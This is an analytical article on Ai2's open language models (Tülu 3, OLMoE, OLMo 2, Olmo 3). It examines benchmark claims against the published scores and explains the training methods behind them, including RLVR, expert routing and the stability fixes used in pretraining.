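Tülu 3's narrow lead over Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on two scores that Ai2 did not measure. Ai2 took Haiku's score on one reasoning test from Anthropic's documentation, and estimated Haiku's score on a truthfulness test statistically from the other scores in the table. On the other ten tests, Haiku averages 76.5 and Tülu 3 averages 76.2. The lead over GPT-4o mini is better supported, but nearly half of it comes from a reading test on which GPT-4o mini scored a strangely low 36.3.

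VentureBeat wrote that Tülu 3 brought open models "up to par" with OpenAI's GPT models, Claude and Google's Gemini. The table supports something more modest, since it contains no Gemini model and none of the three companies' flagships. (Farhadi himself called evaluations "bogus" around the launch, according to The Letter Two.)

Lebrecht made the strongest claim, that "now anybody can post-train a model as good as the closed-sourced ones". Her claim is better supported on access than on quality. The final training runs for the 70B model took roughly 7,300 GPU-hours, which a well-equipped university could manage, and Ai2 published the data and code needed to repeat them. That figure excludes the experiments that led to the recipe, but later users don't need to repeat those.

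Still, Ai2 relied on closed models to make the data. GPT-4o wrote many of the example answers and judged the pairs of answers. Ai2 could probably have replaced it as a judge, because in a trial, models trained on Llama 3.1 405B's judgements averaged 57.2, while those trained on GPT-4o's averaged 57.3. Ai2 didn't run a similar comparison for the written answers.

### The 405B model and DeepSeek

Ai2 released Tülu 3 405B on 30 January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled technology investors with its cheaply trained models. In *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes to surpass the performance of DeepSeek* (2025), Ai2 reported that the model had "a consistent edge over DeepSeek V3", especially when safety tests were included, and that its performance was "competitive or superior" to GPT-4o's.

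VentureBeat, in an article excerpted in Kowatek's *Ai2 releases Tülu 3, a fully open-source model that bests DeepSeek v3*, reported average scores of 80.7 for Tülu, 75.9 for DeepSeek V3 and 81.6 for GPT-4o. Averaging the individual scores that Lambert and colleagues published gives the same figures for Tülu and GPT-4o, but 78.3 for DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek V3 therefore trails Tülu by 2.4 points, half the gap VentureBeat reported. The last column below also leaves out AlpacaEval 2, the test with the widest spread of scores.

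| Model | Average with safety | Without safety | Without safety or AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 81.6 | 80.5 | 82.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 80.7 | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 79.0 | 78.1 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 82.2 |

On the eight tests in the last column, the four models are within a point and a half of each other, and Tülu is only half a point ahead of Meta's own version. These tests could barely separate the leading general models of the time, and much of Tülu's strength evidently came from the Llama base model. Ai2 also compared Tülu with DeepSeek's general model rather than R1, the reasoning model that had drawn most of the attention.

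The recipe worked at this size, which was the main thing Ai2 wanted to test. In the RLVR stage, Ai2 used 256 GPUs and trained only on MATH problems because the model already did so well on GSM8K. MATH performance rose by more than 5 points within 25 training steps and was still climbing at step 75, when Ai2 stopped because it was short of computing power.

Outsiders cannot rebuild Tülu 3's Llama base from scratch, though some coverage called the model "fully open-source". Lambert said that Tülu 3 405B was not fully open source because Ai2 had no part in the pretraining, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open-source LLMs*. Hajishirzi's remark "We don't leverage any closed datasets", quoted in the forum post *Ai2 releases Tülu 3, a fully open-source model*, can therefore apply only to the post-training.

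### Farhadi on American leadership

Ai2 said the 405B model showed that the United States could produce competitive open-source AI free from the influence of big technology companies, GeekWire reported. That claim was odd because the model was built on one of Meta's. Hajishirzi was more careful in Tech Brew's *Allen Institute says its open-source model can beat DeepSeek* (2025), saying that Ai2 had applied its training to an American open model and shown that this could close the gap with DeepSeek V3 or even beat it.

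Two weeks later, on GeekWire's podcast, Farhadi called DeepSeek's success "a proof point that open source will win", because researchers had built on one another's published work. He argued that openness was the only way for America to keep its edge, because no amount of spending would make the country as fast "without communal, global efforts".

Ai2 published RLVR in November 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 report described a technique in January that Hajishirzi called "pretty much, I would even argue, identical". She did not know whether DeepSeek had copied it, and thought each team could have reached it independently. Ai2's engineers were soon studying DeepSeek's papers for ways to train more efficiently. This supports Farhadi's view that open research moves faster. It gives much less support to the idea that openness keeps America ahead, because a published method helps Chinese developers as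 much as American ones. To argue that faster research keeps America ahead, Farhadi would need to show that Americans are better placed to use shared research, or that closed American companies would fall behind without it.

### RLVR after Tülu 3

Ai2 kept developing the recipe and used a later version, Tülu 3.1, for OLMo 2 32B. In March 2025, four months after Tülu 3's release, Lambert compared OLMo 2 32B with Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B in Interconnects' *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*. He found that the two were very similar after pretraining, but that Gemma was "way better after post-training".

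RLVR spread quickly. Lambert recalled in Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* (2026) that by the time Alibaba released Qwen 3 in 2025, a research community was forming to study reinforcement learning on its predecessor, Qwen 2.5. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a math version of Qwen 2.5 with random rewards, and its score on a set of MATH problems rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards and about 24 for rewarding wrong answers. The random and incorrect rewards generally did not help Llama and OLMo 2 models. Most likely, training brought out methods that Qwen had already learned in pretraining, so a higher score after RLVR does not prove that the model learned anything from the rewards.

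RLVR also needs answers that a program can check, which rules out most of what people ask an assistant to do. Hajishirzi told Tech Brew in 2025 that Ai2 wanted to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a final answer to verify. Its DR Tulu models do this for "deep research", in which an agent searches for sources, reads them and writes up its findings. The training rewards answers according to how well they meet grading criteria.

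The latest model, DR Tulu 2, has 4B parameters and came out on 1 December 2026. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that searching a stored collection of pages during training, instead of the live web, cut search fees in its experiments from $4,548 to $17.52. The savings made it practical to train the agent on longer tasks, with up to 150 searches and other actions in each attempt. On ten benchmarks, using the live web, it averaged 9.7 points more than Tongyi DeepResearch, the strongest earlier open agent.

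## How close did OLMoE and OLMo 2 come when everything was open?

Ai2 trained OLMoE and OLMo 2 from scratch on data that anyone can download, so these models are a more direct test of Farhadi's claim than Molmo or Tülu 3 are.

By early 2025 these models had caught up with some rivals. OLMo 2 7B matched Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with about a quarter of the training computation, and OLMo 2 32B was roughly level with OpenAI's small model, GPT-4o mini. The best closed models were still well ahead. In 2026, Ai2's strongest fully open model was far behind them on an independent index.

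### Eight experts out of 64

An ordinary, "dense" language model uses all its parameters on every token. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that uses about 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters on each token. Each layer of a dense model contains a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. OLMoE replaces this network with 64 smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token.

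The router gives every expert a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j)

output = Σ p_i · E_i(x), summed over the eight experts with the highest scores

Here x is the list of numbers representing the token at that layer, r_i is the router's score for expert i, and E_i(x) is expert i's result. Suppose a much smaller layer had four experts and the router picked two. If the scores were 2, 1, 0 and −1, the shares would be about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Only the first two experts would run, and the output would be 0.64 · E_1(x) + 0.24 · E_2(x). The router might pick a different pair for the next token.

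A router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others nearly useless. Ai2 therefore added a penalty for uneven use and a smaller penalty for very large router scores, which can make training unstable. Muennighoff and colleagues also tested design choices that other developers had recommended. Giving all tokens one shared expert did not help, and starting from an existing dense model was worthwhile only on a small computing budget.

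The table below compares base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Fully open data? | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2B | No | 38.2 | 43.5 |
| DCLM 1B | 1.4B | Yes | 48.5 | 57.6 |
| OLMoE | 1.3B | Yes | 54.1 | 62.1 |
| OLMo 7B (July 2024) | 6.9B | Yes | 54.9 | 68.0 |
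| DCLM 7B | 6.9B | Yes | 64.4 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0B | No | 66.9 | 79.5 |

OLMoE easily beat the dense models that run at about the same speed. But a computer has to hold all 6.9 billion parameters in memory, since any expert may be needed for the next token. Someone with limited memory would compare OLMoE with the 7B models, and several of those were better. After post-training, OLMoE averaged 57.7 on seven tests, just ahead of larger mixture-of-experts models from Alibaba (57.3) and DeepSeek (57.0). Neither comparison included a closed model, so the results are better evidence of OLMoE's efficiency than of how close it came to models from companies like OpenAI.

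Ai2 released an iPhone app for OLMoE on 11 February 2025. Ai2 wrote in *Latest research* that the app let anyone test the model "privately and securely". Farhadi co-authored the paper *OLMoE*.

### Keeping a long training run stable

For OLMo 2, Ai2 went back to dense models and reused OLMoE's pretraining data. This came to about 3.9 trillion tokens, more than 95% of them from the web. The main obstacle was that Ai2's earlier models had trained erratically. After each batch, the training program calculates the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the text, and a gradient, which sets the direction and size of the next adjustment to the model. In the April 2024 OLMo, both sometimes shot up suddenly, and the gradients grew slowly throughout the run. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) reported in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that larger models spiked more often and that these problems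 would eventually have made training at larger scales impossible.

The team examined the batches where spikes occurred and found many documents in which a short sequence repeated many times. The same sequence might cause a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or cause none once the team had reshuffled the data. Still, removing every document with 32 or more consecutive repeats of a sequence of up to 13 tokens made spikes rarer, though it did not affect the gradual growth of the gradients.

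The second fix concerned the random numbers that a model's parameters start from. The old method gave later layers smaller starting values. The new one drew every parameter from the same bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. To compare them, Walsh and colleagues ran 50 documents through untrained models and measured how much the signal grew or shrank on its way through the layers:

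λ = (1 / number of layers) · log(‖v′‖ / ‖v‖)

The size of the signal is ‖v‖ at the first layer and ‖v′‖ at the last. It stays the same at λ = 0, but at λ = 0.1 a 32-layer model would magnify it about 25 times (e^3.2 ≈ 24.5). The new method kept λ closer to zero for both the signal and the gradients. In a training run the team had set up to go wrong quickly, the share of gradient readings at least seven standard deviations from the recent average fell from 0.40% to 0.03%, and the loss spikes disappeared. The model learned slightly more slowly, but the team made up for this with other settings.

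The third group of changes stops numbers inside the model from growing too large. Each layer has an attention step, which combines information from different tokens, and a feedforward network, and it adds the output of each to the running signal. OLMo 2 rescales these outputs to a standard size before adding them, whereas the earlier OLMo rescaled the inputs. OLMo 2 also rescales the "queries" and "keys" that attention compares to decide which tokens matter to each other.

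### Dolmino and averaged models

After pretraining, OLMo 2 was poor at mathematics. Ai2 addressed this in mid-training with Dolmino, a collection of about 843 billion tokens of filtered web pages, academic papers, encyclopedia articles, questions with answers, and mathematics. The mathematics made up only 10.7 billion tokens, most of them synthetic. Ai2 tested individual sources in small training runs before deciding what to include, then trained OLMo 2 on samples from the collection while gradually lowering the learning rate to zero.

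It did this several times for each model. Ai2 trained the 7B on the same 50 billion tokens three times, each time starting from the same checkpoint but with the data in a different order. It then averaged the three resulting models, parameter by parameter. If one parameter ended at 0.10, 0.13 and 0.16, its final value would be 0.13. For the 13B and 32B models, Ai2 averaged three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion. The finished model is no larger or slower than any of the models averaged to make it.

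OLMo 2 7B scored 67.5 on GSM8K, compared with 27.7 for the April 2024 OLMo. However, its Dolmino training data included GSM8K's practice problems. The team had also used 200 of the test questions to guide its choice of mathematics data, but it excluded them from the reported score.

### Llama's score for a quarter of the computation

OLMo 2 7B trained on 4.05 trillion tokens in all, counting the three mid-training runs. The usual estimate of its training cost is

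6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 4.05 × 10¹² ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOPs.

Walsh and colleagues give 1.8 × 10²³, presumably because the model has slightly more than 7 billion parameters. Their figure for Llama 3.1 8B is 7.2 × 10²³, which corresponds to 15 trillion tokens. The averages below cover ten tests of base models.

| Base model | Training FLOPs (× 10²³) | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.8 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 61.8 |
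| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.2 | 67.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 67.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 4.6 | 68.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 13 | 73.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 35 | 74.9 |

(Walsh and colleagues' table of base models lists 16 for Qwen 2.5 32B, the same as for Qwen's 14B model. Their later table has 35, which fits the 18 trillion tokens they assumed.)

OLMo 2 7B's lead over Llama comes from GSM8K. Without that test, both models average 62.4. Walsh and colleagues set aside four tests, including GSM8K, until development was over, and Llama led on the other three by 55.4 to 53.1. Tying Llama with a quarter of the computation is still a good result. It is also better evidence for fully open development than anything in the Tülu 3 comparisons, because Ai2 did the pretraining itself.

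Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B scored 4.5 points higher than OLMo 2 7B but used more than four times as much training compute. OLMo 2 13B scored slightly higher than Qwen with about half the training compute, but a 13B model takes nearly twice as much compute to run, which matters more than training compute to someone who plans to use a model heavily. The training figures, in FLOPs, cover only the final training, not failed experiments or synthetic data generation. For Gemma, they also exclude the larger "teacher" model whose predictions Google trained it to match.

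### Did OLMo 2 32B beat GPT-4o mini?

Ai2's announcement of 13 March 2025, *OLMo 2 32B*, called the model the first fully open one to outperform GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of popular academic benchmarks. The announcement did not quote Farhadi, so the claim was the institute's. *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, which he co-authored, more cautiously describes the OLMo 2 assistants as "competitive" with the same two models. Ai2 had post-trained them with the Tülu 3 recipe, using answers from permissively licensed models in the preference data.

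OLMo 2 32B averaged 68.8 on ten tests, compared with 65.7 for GPT-4o mini and 60.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. One of the ten is DROP, a reading test on which GPT-4o mini scored oddly low in the Tülu 3 comparison, at about half the score of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ai2 acknowledged in the announcement that formatting problems had sharply lowered the DROP scores of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 32B, so the scores partly reflect how the models laid out their answers. The figures in the last column below are recalculated from Walsh and colleagues' individual scores and do not appear in their paper.

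| Model | Average of 10 | DROP | Average without DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 68.8 | 78.0 | 67.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.1 | 48.3 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.7 | 36.3 | 69.0 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 63.5 | 71.5 | 62.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.5 | 70.2 | 59.4 |

Without DROP, GPT-4o mini leads OLMo 2 by 1.2 points. With DROP included, GPT-4o mini would have needed 67.3 on that test to tie OLMo 2 overall, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than that. The headline is therefore right about GPT-3.5 Turbo and probably wrong about GPT-4o mini, although OLMo 2 and GPT-4o mini were close enough that a different choice of tests could put either ahead. OLMo 2 was better on truthfulness, and GPT-4o mini was much better on competition mathematics (67.9 to 49.7). Ai2 repeated the original claim in its December 2025 newsletter.

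Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects that OLMo 2 13B had passed GPT-3.5 Turbo the autumn before the 32B model did, though he hadn't noticed at the time. He called OLMo 2 32B a "GPT-4 class model", meaning it was comparable to the original GPT-4, then two years old. Ai2's comparison did not include the original GPT-4 or GPT-4o, the flagship at the time.

### Eighteen months behind

In the same article, Lambert estimated that truly open models were about 18 months behind the closed laboratories and said the gap had stayed fairly steady. He attributed much of the gap to money. DeepSeek reportedly had at least ten times as much computing power as Ai2, and he thought fully open developers with similar resources would come quite close to closed ones on standard academic tests. OLMo 2's efficiency makes that plausible for base models, but it is less plausible for post-training, where Gemma 3 had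 a lead.

Meanwhile, the leading companies had moved on to reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Lambert admitted in his farewell essay for Interconnects that Ai2 had been too slow to react, despite having done similar work for Tülu 3. The team had hoped to release its response, Olmo 3, by June or July 2025, but it didn't come out until 20 November.

"Olmo 3 proves that openness and performance can advance together," Farhadi said in the press release, which GeekWire quoted. The best evidence for this is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a version that Ai2 announced in *Olmo 3* on 12 December after further reinforcement learning. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) compared it with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released earlier that year. AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA asks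 graduate-level science questions, and IFBench checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Test | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.6 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| GPQA | 36.4 | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| MMLU | 77.1 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| IFBench | 36.4 | 68.1 | 37.3 |

Across all 16 tests that Ettinger and colleagues reported, Olmo averages 75.9 and Qwen 75.1. Without IFBench, where Olmo leads by more than 30 points, Qwen averages 77.6 and Olmo 76.5. The tests also include ZebraLogic, where Olmo trailed Qwen even though Spiesberger and colleagues found the logic test's questions in Olmo's training data.

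Ettinger and colleagues concluded, fairly it seems, that Olmo had narrowed the gap to the best open-weight models of its size with roughly a sixth of the training tokens. Training Olmo 3 Think took 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour, excluding the research that produced the recipe. The improvement over OLMo 2 supports Farhadi's sentence if he meant only that a fully open model can improve a great deal in eight months. The comparison included no closed models, which had also improved, so it does not show that open development was catching up with closed development.

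### An outside measurement

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, combines several difficult benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. The scores below all appear to come from version 4 of the index, which the company used for most of 2026. The April scores for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 are from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the GPT-5.2 score is from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The Olmo score is from *ai2 Models*, a page that republishes the company's results.

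| Model | Access | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 51 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Fully open | 13.9 |

Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, so size accounts for some of the difference. But Google's Gemma 4 31B, slightly smaller than Olmo, was one of the two highest-scoring open-weight models from outside China that April. This is consistent with Lambert's remark that Olmo was far from the frontier even for its size.

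The index also gives a rough idea of the delay. Artificial Analysis reported that the best closed model of a year earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 35, and the best open-weight model, a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, scored 22. Olmo 3.1 scored well below both when it came out in December 2025. The detailed results suggest why it looked so much better in Ai2's own tests. Olmo got 77.3% on AIME 2025, but zero on both a test of long documents and a hard test of command-line work. By 2026 companies were selling models largely on their ability to do command-line work.

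Artificial Analysis moved to a harder version of the index in October 2026 and has not scored any Olmo model on it. It ranks the Olmo models joint first for openness, at 89 out of 100. The most open model with a score on the new index is Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which has 83 for openness and 14 for intelligence. Amazon's open-weight Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, scored about 38 on the new index.

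Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, calculated that a closed model had first reached Ergo's level six months earlier. By the same method, he put the best Chinese open-weight models four to six months behind the closed frontier, and earlier American ones eight or nine months behind. These estimates don't cover fully open models, whose developers usually have much less to spend. Lambert had told Turing Post in February that he saw no reason to expect open models of any kind to catch up, because "resources and talent determine outcomes". He said Ai2 had spent millions of dollars on synthetic data for Olmo 3, while the leading companies' spending on computing was approaching billions.

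The newest models in the Olmo line are meant for researchers who want to study how models learn, not to close that gap. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented the five fully open base models on 30 November 2026. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight processors. The largest, with 2.7 billion parameters, averages 56.5 on Ai2's tests, about the same as the 56.7 of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B, which was trained on more than twice as much text. Ai2 also released 1,707 checkpoints from the five training runs.
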